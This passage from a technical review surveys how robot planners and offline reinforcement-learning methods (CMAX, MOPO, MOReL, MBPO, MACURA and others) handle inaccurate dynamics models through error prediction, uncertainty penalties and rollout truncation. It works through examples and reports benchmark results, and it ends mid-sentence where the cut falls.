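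In a simulated test, a gripper had to push a cube around obstacles that were missing from the model. CMAX succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 17 for a planner whose model included the obstacles. Two methods that learned corrections to the model succeeded in 10 and 3 trials, probably because they needed more experience than one trial provides. In a test on a real robot arm, CMAX planned with a model in which a dumbbell was light. The arm could not lift the dumbbell over an obstacle as planned, so the planner penalized lifting it higher, and the arm carried it around the back instead. This took 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light object.

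Correcting the model worked better than CMAX where the model was easy to correct. On a grid of 10,000 cells, 40% of them covered in ice that the model left out, a planner that corrected its model needed 219 steps on average and CMAX needed 231. With 80% ice, they needed 2,185 and 2,869. Q-learning, which uses no model, needed only 996, so neither planner gained from using a model that was wrong about most of the grid.

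The assumption fails when every route to the goal goes through something the model gets wrong. Vemula and colleagues give the example of a spring-loaded door that the model represents as an ordinary one. Every push on the door has a result the model didn't predict, so the planner raises the cost of every push and the robot can't open the door in a reasonable time.

### Using a transition the model gets wrong

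Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev (2020), in *CMAX++*, address this case by storing a value for each listed pair. After a surprise, the robot computes

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + V(s')$$

where $s'$ is the state it really reached and $V(s')$ is its estimate of the remaining cost from there. When a later search comes to that pair, it uses $Q$ as the remaining cost and follows the branch no further, because the model doesn't know what comes next.

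Suppose a robot skids on an icy corner and ends up six steps from the goal. If each step costs 1, the total cost of reaching the goal through that move is $Q = 1 + 6 = 7$. With 1,000 states, CMAX would give the move a cost of 1,000 and take a nine-step detour. CMAX++ would take the icy corner, because 7 is less than the detour's cost of 9.

The new guarantee requires an optimistic model, one that never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal. A model that treats a heavy object as light meets this condition. The robot then reaches the goal in at most $|S|^3$ steps, and if it repeats the task often enough, it eventually finds the lowest-cost path. The assumption fails if there is a real shortcut where the model predicts a wall.

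Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev tested both methods on a simulated track with patches of ice, using ten random placements of the ice and a target of 200 laps for each. CMAX did well in the first few laps but then got stuck inside a patch because it had penalized every way out. It finished in only two of the ten cases. CMAX++ finished in all ten, although its early laps were slower. An adaptive version, which follows CMAX at first and gradually switches to CMAX++, also finished in all ten and was faster than either method throughout.

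### Choosing among several models

A robot may have several models that fail in different places. LaGrassa and Kroemer (2022), in *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models*, gave a robot arm a simulator and two sets of simple formulas, one for picking up and placing a rod and one for opening a drawer. For each skill and model, a small network learned to predict the model's error $\hat{d}(s,a)$ from real transitions. The model's precondition is the set of states and actions where the predicted error is below a limit:

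$$\text{pre}(M) = \{(s,a) : \hat{d}(s,a) < d_{\max}\}$$

The network predicts an error in centimeters instead of a yes or no, so an operator can set a strict limit for a delicate task and a loose one for an easy task without retraining. Every real transition is also useful for every model, since each model can predict it afterward.

Underestimating an error is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate can lead the robot to attempt a plan that fails. The training loss therefore penalizes underestimates more. Suppose the error in some situation is 2 cm half the time and 10 cm the other half. An ordinary squared loss would lead the network to predict 6 cm, while a squared loss that weights underestimates three times as heavily would lead it to predict 8 cm.

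The models' average errors, in centimeters, show why the robot needed all three:

| Skill | Pick-and-place formulas | Drawer formulas | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the rod | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| Lift and drop it | 8.3 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| Open the drawer | 16.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 |

The simulator was by far the slowest, and on average it was not the most accurate for any skill. But it could represent a rod pivoting in the gripper, which the formulas left out.

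For each action, the planner uses the fastest model whose precondition holds, and drops the action if none does. It also considers actions the fast models can predict before those that need the simulator. In ten trials per task, it took an average of 0.4 seconds to plan how to put the rod in a box, compared with 31 seconds using the simulator alone. For putting the rod in a drawer, the times were 3.7 and 103 seconds.

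With the pick-and-place formulas alone, planning for the box took 0.2 seconds, but the plans often failed. The plans the planner rated best gripped the rod by its end, because the formulas treat a gripped rod as firmly attached, while a real rod held there swings down and drops. The preconditions prevented much of this model exploitation by steering the planner toward grips near the rod's center.

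### Choosing which mistakes to make

A planner that avoids doubtful transitions also stops collecting data about them. LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer (2024), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models*, therefore let the robot choose its training trajectories. A Gaussian process predicts the model's error, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the planner may use a transition if

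$$\mu + \beta\sigma < d_{\max}$$

During training, $\beta$ rises from about −2 to about 2. With $d_{\max} = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.08$ and $\sigma = 0.03$, the left side is 0.02 at the start, so the robot may try the transition. At the end the left side is 0.14, and the planner rejects the transition unless new data have lowered the estimate. The robot generates several plans that reach the goal and carries out one with a low predicted error, a high uncertainty, or both, so it learns mostly about places it might use.

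Their real-world task was to pour 15 mL of water into a plant's container without spilling more than 5 mL, using a model that ignored the leaves. They report an improvement of about 80% after four real trajectories. The starting state was always the same, and the error predictor took only the action as input, so the task was far simpler than guiding a rope among hooks. Each round of testing used only five problems.

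*Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (Faroni, Odesco and colleagues, 2025) adds error estimates to Monte Carlo tree search, which runs most of its simulations on the actions that have looked best so far. The modified search gives lower priority to actions with high estimated error. Using models trained on 5 to 40 pours, a robot arm poured from a wine bottle to a set level and succeeded more often with this search than with standard methods. The test used a Gaussian process's variance as the error estimate, but the search could also use an estimate learned from past errors. *ActivePusher* (2025), which plans how to push objects, uses a model's uncertainty both to choose training data and to plan.

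### What one failure teaches

| Method | What it stores | Reach of one failure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope classifiers | A trained network | Any scene the network treats as similar | 140,000 to 562,000 transitions |
| CMAX | A list of pairs or spheres | One pair, or one sphere | One failure per pair or sphere |
| CMAX++ | The same, with values | The same | One failure to list a pair, more to learn its value |
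| Model preconditions | An error predictor for each model | Similar states and actions | Four trajectories in the simplest task |

Visit counts don't distinguish successes from failures, but these methods learn more from failures. They differ most in how widely they generalize from each failure. In one CMAX++ experiment, a robot arm lifted a heavy object in a space of 10 million states, and a single failure could flag the same action in up to 575 of them. The flagged states were all neighbors, so the arm would have had to fail again to flag a hook on the other side of the room. A rope classifier can recognize such a hook immediately, but it may also miss the hook, leaving the robot with no warning.

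Learning from one failure is also risky when outcomes are random. Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts an open door, and the door is open nine times in ten. The first time the robot finds it shut, CMAX marks the model's prediction for the shortcut as wrong and sends the robot down the corridor from then on. A classifier trained on many trips would learn that the prediction is usually right.

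### When the world changes

If a floor becomes icy, CMAX adds the first skid to its list and replans at once. A trained classifier or error predictor keeps marking the old predictions as reliable until someone retrains it. But CMAX never removes anything from its list, so if the ice later melts, the robot keeps taking the detour.

Several recent methods correct for a change instead of avoiding it, which requires learning the direction of the error as well as its size. *On-Line Learning for Planning and Control of Underactuated Robots with Uncertain Dynamics* (2025) describes a robot that learns two corrections while it moves, one for the model it plans with and one for its motor commands. *Action Flow Matching for Continual Robot Learning* (2025) adjusts each planned action toward the one the robot would have chosen with an accurate model, while the model is still learning. In *Situationally-Aware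 Dynamics Learning* (2025), a wheeled robot's model accounts for the terrain the robot is on. The robot slowed down in some situations and backed up when something blocked it. The researchers had to stop a comparison with a standard vehicle model because the robot kept tipping over and rolling downhill.

An error predictor is itself a learned model, and it can be wrong in some places while performing well on average. *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, predicting the error in a robot's estimate of its own state. One learned predictor helped on average over the whole task, but it did 3% worse at near range and 1% worse at intermediate range than assuming an average error of zero.

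## How should a planner discount predictions it cannot trust?

The simplest way to use an uncertainty estimate is to subtract a multiple of it from the predicted return. A pessimistic planner ranks each option by $\hat{G} - \lambda\sigma$, where $\hat{G}$ is the option's predicted return, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the planner is. Statisticians call this score a lower confidence bound, because the true return should rarely be below it if $\sigma$ is accurate and $\lambda$ is large enough.

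The delivery robot's ensemble predicted a return of 10.0 for the shortcut, with a disagreement of 2.83, and 8.0 for the corridor, with a disagreement of 0.06. The choice depends on $\lambda$:

| λ | Shortcut's score | Corridor's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | Shortcut |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 8.0 | Shortcut |
| 1 | 7.2 | 7.9 | Corridor |
| 2.5 | 2.9 | 7.8 | Corridor |

The planner switches routes at $\lambda = 2.0/(2.83 - 0.06)$, or about 0.72. The shortcut's score doesn't fall to its true expected return of 3.0 until $\lambda$ reaches about 2.5. Choosing the right route therefore requires a much smaller $\lambda$ than computing a valid lower bound for both routes.

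### Subtracting doubt from each simulated reward

Pessimism matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log and can't find out by trial that it overrated a plan.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply the penalty at every simulated step. Their method replaces the reward with

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$$

where $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the transition model's error. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on the penalized rewards. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error, the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return.

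To see why, write $V(s)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ really earns from state $s$. The amount by which the model overrates the outcome of one step is

$$g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{P}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[V(s')]$$

Subtracting this amount at every step of a rollout recovers the true return $J(\pi)$ exactly:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P},\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t - \gamma g_t\big)\Big]$$

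This formula averages over simulated states, unlike Zhu and colleagues' formula for the same gap. An offline agent can generate as many simulated states as it needs.

The agent can't compute $g$, because it knows neither $V$ nor $P$, but it can limit how large $g$ is. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then $V$ lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose $u$ is at least the total variation between the predicted and true distributions over next states. The model then puts at most a share $u$ of the probability in the wrong place, so $g$ is at most $uR/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $\lambda = \gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ gives

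$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P},\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t - \lambda u_t\big)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the penalized return, which the planner maximizes. Yu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy earns at least $J(\pi) - 2\lambda\varepsilon(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$, where $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the discounted total of $u$ along $\pi$'s rollouts. The factor of two is there because the model may underestimate $\pi$'s return by as much as $\lambda\varepsilon(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The policy that collected the data should have a small $\varepsilon$, so MOPO should do at least about as well as that policy.

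The bound can be very loose. Take the robot on the ledge, which earns 1 per step, has a 1% chance of falling at each step and plans with a model that omits falls. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the model predicts a return of 100, but the true expected return is about 50. The theory sets $\lambda$ to 99, so an error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward at each step, and the penalized return is only 1. The bound is this loose because the proof assumes that a fall could reduce the robot's expected return by as much as 100, the highest possible value of any state, when being on the ledge is really worth about 50. *Meta Review* (2020), a summary of the referees' opinions on MOPO from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, lists the loose bound among the limitations.

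A second version of the proof assumes that $V$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between states. The penalty is then $\gamma L$ times the distance between the predicted and true distributions, so small errors in the prediction incur only a small penalty. Yu and colleagues consider the assumption generally impossible to verify. *WOMBET* (2026), which plans by search and generates training data for a related task, relies on this assumption to show that its uncertainty penalty gives a lower bound.

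In practice, no one has a $u$ that is sure to exceed the error. MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member outputs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this has no guarantee, and they choose $\lambda$ by hand. $\lambda$ should be larger if $u$ understates the error and smaller if $u$ overstates it. In Singh's study of a legged robot, disagreement understated the errors more the further ahead the model predicted. When that happens, a single $\lambda$ can't suit every horizon.

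### Treating unfamiliar territory as a dead end

The other main form of pessimism makes a yes-or-no decision about each prediction. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide state-action pairs into known and unknown and add an artificial state called HALT, which has no exit. The planner uses the modified model

$$\hat{P}_p(\cdot \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{HALT} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s = \text{HALT} \\ \hat{P}(\cdot \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

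and HALT gives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. A simulated trajectory that takes an unknown action therefore goes to HALT and loses reward for the rest of the rollout. HALT resembles the dead end in the first of E3's two plans, and is the reverse of R-max's optimism about unknown pairs.

In their theoretical analysis, Kidambi and colleagues call a state-action pair known if the predicted distribution is guaranteed to be within total variation distance $\alpha$ of the true one. In their experiments, they instead trained four models and called a pair unknown if any two models' predictions differed by more than a threshold.

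They prove that a policy's return in the modified model can't exceed its true return by much if $\alpha$ is small. As the data grow, the regret is at most

$$\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

where rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and $T$ is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. The fraction in front is the largest regret possible. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 90% of that maximum if the best policy reaches unknown territory at step 10, but only 5% if it gets there at step 300. Kidambi and colleagues also show that in the worst case no offline algorithm can do much better, because the log contains nothing about what lies beyond its edge.

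A threshold treats every known prediction as fully reliable. If the delivery robot's disagreement threshold were 3, the shortcut would count as known and keep its predicted return of 10.0, so the robot would take it. With a threshold of 2, the robot would not take the shortcut, whatever return the model predicted. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts the two methods in the same way and likens MOPO's penalties to those of VI-LCB, an algorithm based on lower confidence bounds.

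The gradual penalty also has a weakness, because it depends on the size of $u$ even where $u$ is uninformative. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses both a cutoff and a penalty. Its transition model assigns each possible next state an energy, a number that is low for plausible states. The rollout stops if even the most plausible next state has a high energy. Otherwise, the planner subtracts a penalty based on how much an ensemble disagrees about the value of what comes next. The proof requires the disagreement to be accurate only where rollouts continue.

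### From 37 points to 84

Most of these methods have been tested on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data. Its locomotion part has 12 datasets from three simulated robots: the half-cheetah, the hopper and a two-legged walker. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert.

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, the method it builds on, which trains a policy on short rollouts without a penalty. MOPO did better on 11 of the 12 datasets and averaged 37, against 24 for MBPO. They also tested tasks whose solution was not in the data. From recordings of a half-cheetah running, MOPO learned to make it jump while running and earned a return of 4,017. MBPO earned 2,971, and the best recorded trajectory would have earned 1,809. When the task was to make a four-legged robot run at an angle of 30 degrees, MOPO earned 2,531 and MBPO only 14. A policy trained with a penalty on doubtful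 predictions can thus still learn new behavior, as long as the model generalizes well enough to predict it.

MOReL averaged 64 on the same benchmark, compared with 55 for CQL, a leading method without a model. In separate tests, Kidambi and colleagues removed the HALT state. Policies trained without it often did as well as the model-free methods of the time, but on three of the four robots their performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement, which suggests model exploitation. With HALT, learning was stable, and the return in the modified model never rose far above the true return. But pessimism did not make up for bad data. MOReL's hopper scored 2,354 when trained on recordings of random actions, compared with 3,642 when trained on recordings of a partly trained policy.

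Later comparisons give the following averages:

| Method | Year | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 2020 | 70.3 |
| MOBILE | 2023 | 80.0 |
| NEUBAY (no penalty) | 2025 | 80.1 |
| MC-ETM (Fang and colleagues) | 2026 | 80.8 |
| VIPO | 2025 | 83.6 |

MOPO's score in these comparisons is almost double what Yu and colleagues first reported, so scores from 2020 shouldn't be compared with scores from 2026. The recent methods also have similar scores. MC-ETM leads MOBILE by 0.8 points, but the standard deviation of its score across training runs is as high as 2.9 points on a single dataset.

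Fang and colleagues also reran EMPO, an earlier method that uses the same kind of energy-based model but bases its penalty only on how much the predicted states vary. It averaged 35.3, far below its published results. They conclude that accurate predictions are not enough without a suitable penalty.

### What caution costs

NEUBAY's place in the table is surprising because it applies no penalty for uncertainty. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, designed it to maximize average return over an ensemble of 100 models, each representing one way the world might be. The policy uses what has happened so far in the task to infer which kind of world it is in and adapt. NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide where to end a rollout.

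Ni and colleagues illustrate the case against penalties with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and all the recorded data come from it. The second might be better or worse. The ensemble is about ten times as uncertain about the second machine, so with a large enough $\lambda$ the agent plays the first for all 100 turns, even if the second is better. An agent without a penalty tries the second machine briefly and then keeps to whichever is better. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is much better. This works only because trying a machine loses little and a bad result doesn't end the game.

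A penalty for uncertainty was then added to NEUBAY, scaled so that $\lambda = 1$ subtracts one unit of reward when uncertainty equals its average over the dataset.

| λ | Average score on the 12 locomotion datasets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 |
| 1 | 73.1 |
| 5 | 57.4 |

On average, small penalties made no difference and large ones did harm, but penalties helped on some datasets and hurt on others. On data from a mediocre hopper, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. Across all the benchmarks, heavy penalties significantly worsened results on six of eight low-quality datasets, where good behavior is rare and a policy has to go beyond the logged behavior. NEUBAY was weakest on narrow, medium-quality data, where it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets.

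The experiment somewhat favors the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for $\lambda = 0$. They tuned them on performance in the true environment, which is common in this field, but a real offline agent couldn't do that. Someone who has to choose $\lambda$ from the log alone may choose badly.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) shows the same trade-off on a simulated four-legged robot. A larger $\lambda$ kept the policy away from uncertain states and brought its predicted reward closer to what it earned in the simulator, but also lowered the predicted reward. *Puzzle it Out* (2026), which trains teams of agents, instead trains its policy less often on simulated data that two parts of the world model predict differently. This reduces the influence of doubtful predictions without lowering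 their rewards.

### Should the penalty grow with the number of options?

None of these methods accounts for how many plans the planner compared. Some alignment writing argues that the number should matter because of the optimizer's curse: the more options there are, the more the winner is likely to be overrated. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, about 5% of estimates are off by at least two standard deviations. With 40 options, that means about two estimates, and on average one of them is too high. If the options are nearly equal in true value, the planner will probably choose that one. The proposed remedy is to subtract two standard deviations from every estimate before choosing, or five if there are 200,000 options.

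The second figure is generous. Under the same assumptions, about one option in 200,000 is overrated by more than 4.4 standard deviations, and about one in 3.5 million by more than five. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation changes the ranking only when some estimates are more uncertain than others. If all are equally uncertain, every score falls by the same amount and the planner makes the same choice, though its estimate of the outcome is more realistic.

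The argument's proponents acknowledge that its assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly. Similar plans share errors, extreme errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, and many options are too poor to rank first even with a lucky error. For the last problem, they suggest drawing error bars around every estimate, counting the options whose bars overlap with the top option's, computing a smaller penalty from that count, and repeating until the count stops changing. The hard part is estimating how strongly the remaining options' errors are correlated.

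This led to a disagreement about Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that a person can't express as a definite probability. One side sees no use for the concept, because someone offered a bet needs only the overall probability of winning. On this view, a coin of unknown bias should be given the same 50% chance of heads as a coin known to be fair, and an agent that treats the two differently will turn down good bets. The other side accepts this for a single bet, and for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. It argues that a limited reasoner with many options must also track how uncertain its probabilities are, since an option with wide error bars is more likely to be ranked first by mistake.

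The number of options is probably the wrong place to draw this line. The delivery robot has only two routes and still goes wrong, because its estimate for the shortcut is a plain average of two trips. The Bayesian remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed for the optimizer's curse corrects such an estimate before any comparison, by combining it with what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose the robot had expected routes in this building to return about 5, give or take 3. With the ensemble's variance of 8.0 as the error variance, the shortcut's estimate becomes

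$$5 + \frac{3^2}{3^2 + 8.0}(10 - 5) \approx 7.6$$

The corridor's estimate stays at 8.0, and the robot takes the corridor without an extra penalty. If the prior beliefs and error variances are right, estimates corrected this way are not too high on average, even for the chosen option, whether there are two options or 200,000. The case for an extra penalty is therefore strongest when the agent has no good prior, which is common when a neural network makes predictions about situations far from its training data.

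### Does pessimism rule out good new ideas?

Any penalty on unfamiliarity also penalizes unfamiliar plans that would work. Critics of pessimism raise this as a serious problem for advanced AI systems, which would be valuable partly because they could find solutions nobody has tried.

Proponents of the statistical argument reply that the penalty should depend on what the agent doesn't know, so that it shrinks as the agent learns. If a new plan might be very good or very bad, the agent should next look for a safe way to learn more about it, such as a small-scale experiment. Once the uncertainty has fallen, the agent can judge the plan on its merits. To do this, the agent needs to represent what it is unsure about and weigh the value of an experiment against its risk. Changing the reward isn't enough, because a single score can lower a plan's rank but can't lead the agent to investigate it.

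A large penalty prolongs this investigation. Suppose the door on the shortcut is open nine times in ten, which makes the shortcut worth 9.0, compared with 8.0 for the corridor. The return on a single trip has a standard deviation of 3, so the standard error of the average after $n$ trips is $3/\sqrt{n}$. If the average comes out at 9.0 and the planner subtracts two standard errors, the shortcut scores higher than the corridor only after more than 36 trips, or more than 225 if the planner subtracts five. The pessimistic planner won't choose these trips itself, so something else has to send the robot to the door.

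The robot can easily test its prediction by checking the door when it has no parcel to deliver. A plan whose first trial could destroy the robot may have no safe test, and an offline agent can't run any tests.

### Cautious rollouts, optimistic exploration

An agent that can still collect data has reason to avoid uncertain predictions while it trains in simulation, because the policy may learn from their errors. When it acts in the real environment, it has reason to seek out situations where the model's predictions are uncertain, because the results help correct the model.

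Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, do both with one formula. At each step, the policy proposes a few actions. The program simulates a short trajectory from each of them and computes the score

$$\sum_{i} \big(r_i + \alpha u_i\big)$$

where $u_i$ is the variance among the ensemble's predictions at step $i$. It then takes the first action of the trajectory with the highest score. In rollouts that train the policy, $\alpha$ is negative, and in the real environment it is positive. Because the bonus comes on top of the predicted reward, the agent explores uncertain places that also look profitable and doesn't waste time on, for example, all the ways of falling over. The policy itself still trains on the ordinary rewards, so it doesn't learn to value uncertainty for its own sake.

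Unlike methods that generate a rollout first and then discard or penalize its doubtful parts, COPlanner looks several steps ahead, so it can avoid a safe-looking action that leads to unfamiliar states two steps later. In most experiments it considered five actions and looked five steps ahead, with $\alpha = -2$ in simulation and $\alpha = 1$ in the environment.

Wang and colleagues added COPlanner to two existing methods:

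| Base method | Tasks | Gain in average performance |
|---|---|---|
| MBPO | 8 DeepMind Control tasks | 16.9% |
| MBPO | 4 MuJoCo tasks | 32.8% |
| DreamerV3 | 8 DeepMind Control tasks, from images | 9.6% |

COPlanner also reduced the data needed. On a walking task, MBPO took 100,000 steps to reach a score of 700 without COPlanner and about 60,000 with it. Adding COPlanner to DreamerV3 cut the data it needed by more than half.

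They then tested optimistic exploration and cautious rollouts separately on four tasks. Optimistic exploration alone brought large gains on all four. Cautious rollouts alone helped less and sometimes did harm on the two image-based tasks. On one, learning was slower at first. On the other, where rewards are rare, one training run never found a useful policy. Combining the two methods worked best. So in these tests, where the agent could collect new data, improving the model helped more than avoiding its errors.

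COPlanner was tested only on simulated tasks. It has no separate check for outcomes that can't be undone, so its exploration is safe only where the reward model predicts a low reward for such an outcome. It also takes more computing time, because it plans several steps ahead for every action, simulated or real.

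## How far should a simulated trajectory be followed?

A penalty lowers the score of a doubtful prediction, but the rollout still continues from the predicted state, and an error there affects every later step. An agent can instead end the rollout before the error spreads. A shorter rollout contains fewer errors but covers fewer of an action's consequences, so the agent has to estimate the rest from stored values.

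### Short rollouts from real states

Earlier methods often started every rollout at the beginning of the task, so simulating the end of a 1,000-step task took a rollout of nearly 1,000 steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which MOPO later adapted to fixed logs. MBPO instead starts each rollout from a random state in the agent's real experience, simulates $k$ steps with the current policy, and stores the result. Real experience covers every stage of the task, so many short rollouts do too. Soft Actor-Critic, a model-free learner, then trains the policy on the stored data.

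Their theory gives a lower bound on the policy's true return, which equals the simulated return minus

$$\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\Big[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi) + 2\varepsilon_\pi\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the highest reward, $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's error on the data it was trained on, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data. The first term accounts for starting from states the old policy chose, and it shrinks as rollouts get longer. The second accounts for using the model. One more step reduces the first term by at most $\varepsilon_\pi$ and raises the second by at least $2\varepsilon_\pi$, so the bound is always best at $k = 0$, which means not using the model.

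Janner and colleagues considered this too pessimistic, because the bound doesn't account for how well the model generalizes to a new policy. They measured the model's error as the policy changed and found that it grew, but more slowly when the model had more training data. A revised bound replaces the second term with $k\varepsilon_{m'}$, where $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error under the new policy. Another step is then worthwhile as long as $\varepsilon_{m'} < \gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best length is 69 steps for a model error of 0.05, 11 steps for 0.09, and still zero for 0.1 or more.

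In practice, "When to Trust Your Model" chose the rollout length $k$ by experiment. On the hopper, the best schedule raised $k$ from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping $k$ at 1 retained much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but they trained the policy less well than shorter ones did, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.

A single simulated step helps a lot, partly because it shows what the current policy would do in states the agent visited under older policies. The extra data also let the agent make 20 to 40 policy updates per real step, more than is usually stable without a model. When Janner and colleagues gave the model-free learner a similar number of updates without simulated data, it learned only slightly faster. With the model, the agent controlled a simulated four-legged robot as well after 300,000 real steps as the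 model-free learner did after 3 million.

*When to Trust Your Model* also checked whether policies exploited the model's errors. On the hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across the other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. Short rollouts probably weren't the only thing that limited exploitation, because MBPO also keeps collecting real data, which can correct the errors a policy exploits. On a fixed dataset, where no such correction is possible, MBPO scored well below MOPO.

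### From "when" to "where"

MBPO's schedule lengthens all rollouts as training goes on, as if the model improved everywhere at the same rate. Suppose the delivery robot simulates 100 rollouts from recorded states. In 90 of them, it stays in the corridor, where its model is accurate. In the other 10, it enters an unexplored wing after two steps, and every prediction from then on is wrong.

| Rule | Accurate steps | Wrong steps |
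|---|---|---|
| Always 2 steps | 200 | 0 |
| Always 20 steps | 1,820 | 180 |
| Stop at the wing, or after 20 steps | 1,820 | 0 |

No fixed length does as well as the local rule. A length of 2 leaves accurate predictions in the corridor unused, and anything longer adds wrong data from the wing. But the robot can't see directly where its model is wrong, so it has to stop at some sign of uncertainty, such as disagreement among the ensemble members. If the members happened to agree in 5 of the 10 rollouts that enter the wing, 90 wrong steps would enter the data.

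Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, turned the local rule into an algorithm called MACURA. It ends a rollout when the simulated state leaves the region

$$\mathcal{E} = \{s : u(s,a) < \kappa\}$$

where the policy chooses the action $a$, $u$ is the ensemble's disagreement and $\kappa$ is a threshold. They prove that the model can overrate a policy's return by no more than the worst one-step error inside $\mathcal{E}$, accumulated over the rollout. An agent can therefore limit the damage by shrinking the region instead of shortening every rollout. The proof also requires stopping when the real trajectory would leave the region. The agent can't observe that during a simulation, so the algorithm checks only the simulated trajectory.

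MACURA computes $u$ by measuring the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions of every pair of ensemble members. If two members predict a single quantity with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $d$, the divergence is $d^2/(8\sigma^2)$. A gap of 1 between the means gives a divergence of 0.125 if $\sigma = 1$ but 12.5 if $\sigma = 0.1$, so the same gap counts for more when both members predict little noise.

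MACURA updates the threshold during training. All rollouts start from real states, where the model should be most reliable, so MACURA bases the threshold on the uncertainties at the first step. It takes their 95th percentile, averages this over all rounds of rollouts so far, and multiplies the average by a factor $\xi$. Rollouts also end after at most ten steps, because small errors can add up even inside the region. The ten-step limit and the 95% level were the same for all tasks, but $\xi$ had to be tuned for each.

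On standard simulated robots, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO, especially on the four-legged robot and the humanoid, and often ended with a better policy than Soft Actor-Critic. Some of this advantage came from exploration rather than the stopping rule. Unlike MBPO in the main comparison, MACURA added correlated noise to the actions it took in the environment itself, as opposed to the learned model. Without the noise, MACURA did substantially worse on the humanoid.

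Other tests on the humanoid do support the rule. Fixed thresholds made learning unstable, and so did a large $\xi$, which let the policy exploit the model. Learning was also unstable with a very small $\xi$, probably because the simulated data covered too few situations and the learned values overfitted. When Frauenknecht and colleagues replaced their measure with the divergence of one member from the rest, training failed altogether. Lu and colleagues had found that this kind of measure was almost unrelated to the model's true error.

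A local rule works only if disagreement ranks one-step errors well. Singh first tested this on the four-legged robot's model with four test trajectories, and the ranking held in 23 of 45 state dimensions, about what chance would give. With 20 test trajectories, it held in 44 of 45.

Newer systems apply similar rules to models that predict compressed images. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) describes a robot arm that handles moving objects. At each step, the system samples several predictions, and it ends the rollout when their variance exceeds the 90th percentile of the variances on the training data, or after ten steps. Rollouts are therefore longer for smooth motion than for motion after a collision. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use ensemble disagreement to exclude unreliable rollouts from policy training and, as in COPlanner, to guide exploration.

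### Separating model error from the world's randomness

A rule that checks one step at a time can miss small errors that add up over many steps, as they did for the robot on the ledge. MACURA's ten-step limit is a crude protection against this.

A second problem with long rollouts in MBPO and MACURA is that simulated states spread out more than real ones would. These methods choose a random ensemble member for each prediction, so differences between the members enter the trajectory as if they were randomness in the world. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) addresses both problems with a method called Infoprop.

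For a single quantity, Infoprop first combines the members' predictions into one estimate with mean $\bar\mu$ and variance $\bar\sigma^2$, which stands for the world's own randomness. The spread of the members' means around $\bar\mu$ gives a second variance, $\sigma_\Delta^2$, which stands for model error. Infoprop then draws a sample $\hat{s}$ from a random member, as the older methods do, but treats it as a noisy measurement of the real next state. Given that measurement, the next state has mean and variance

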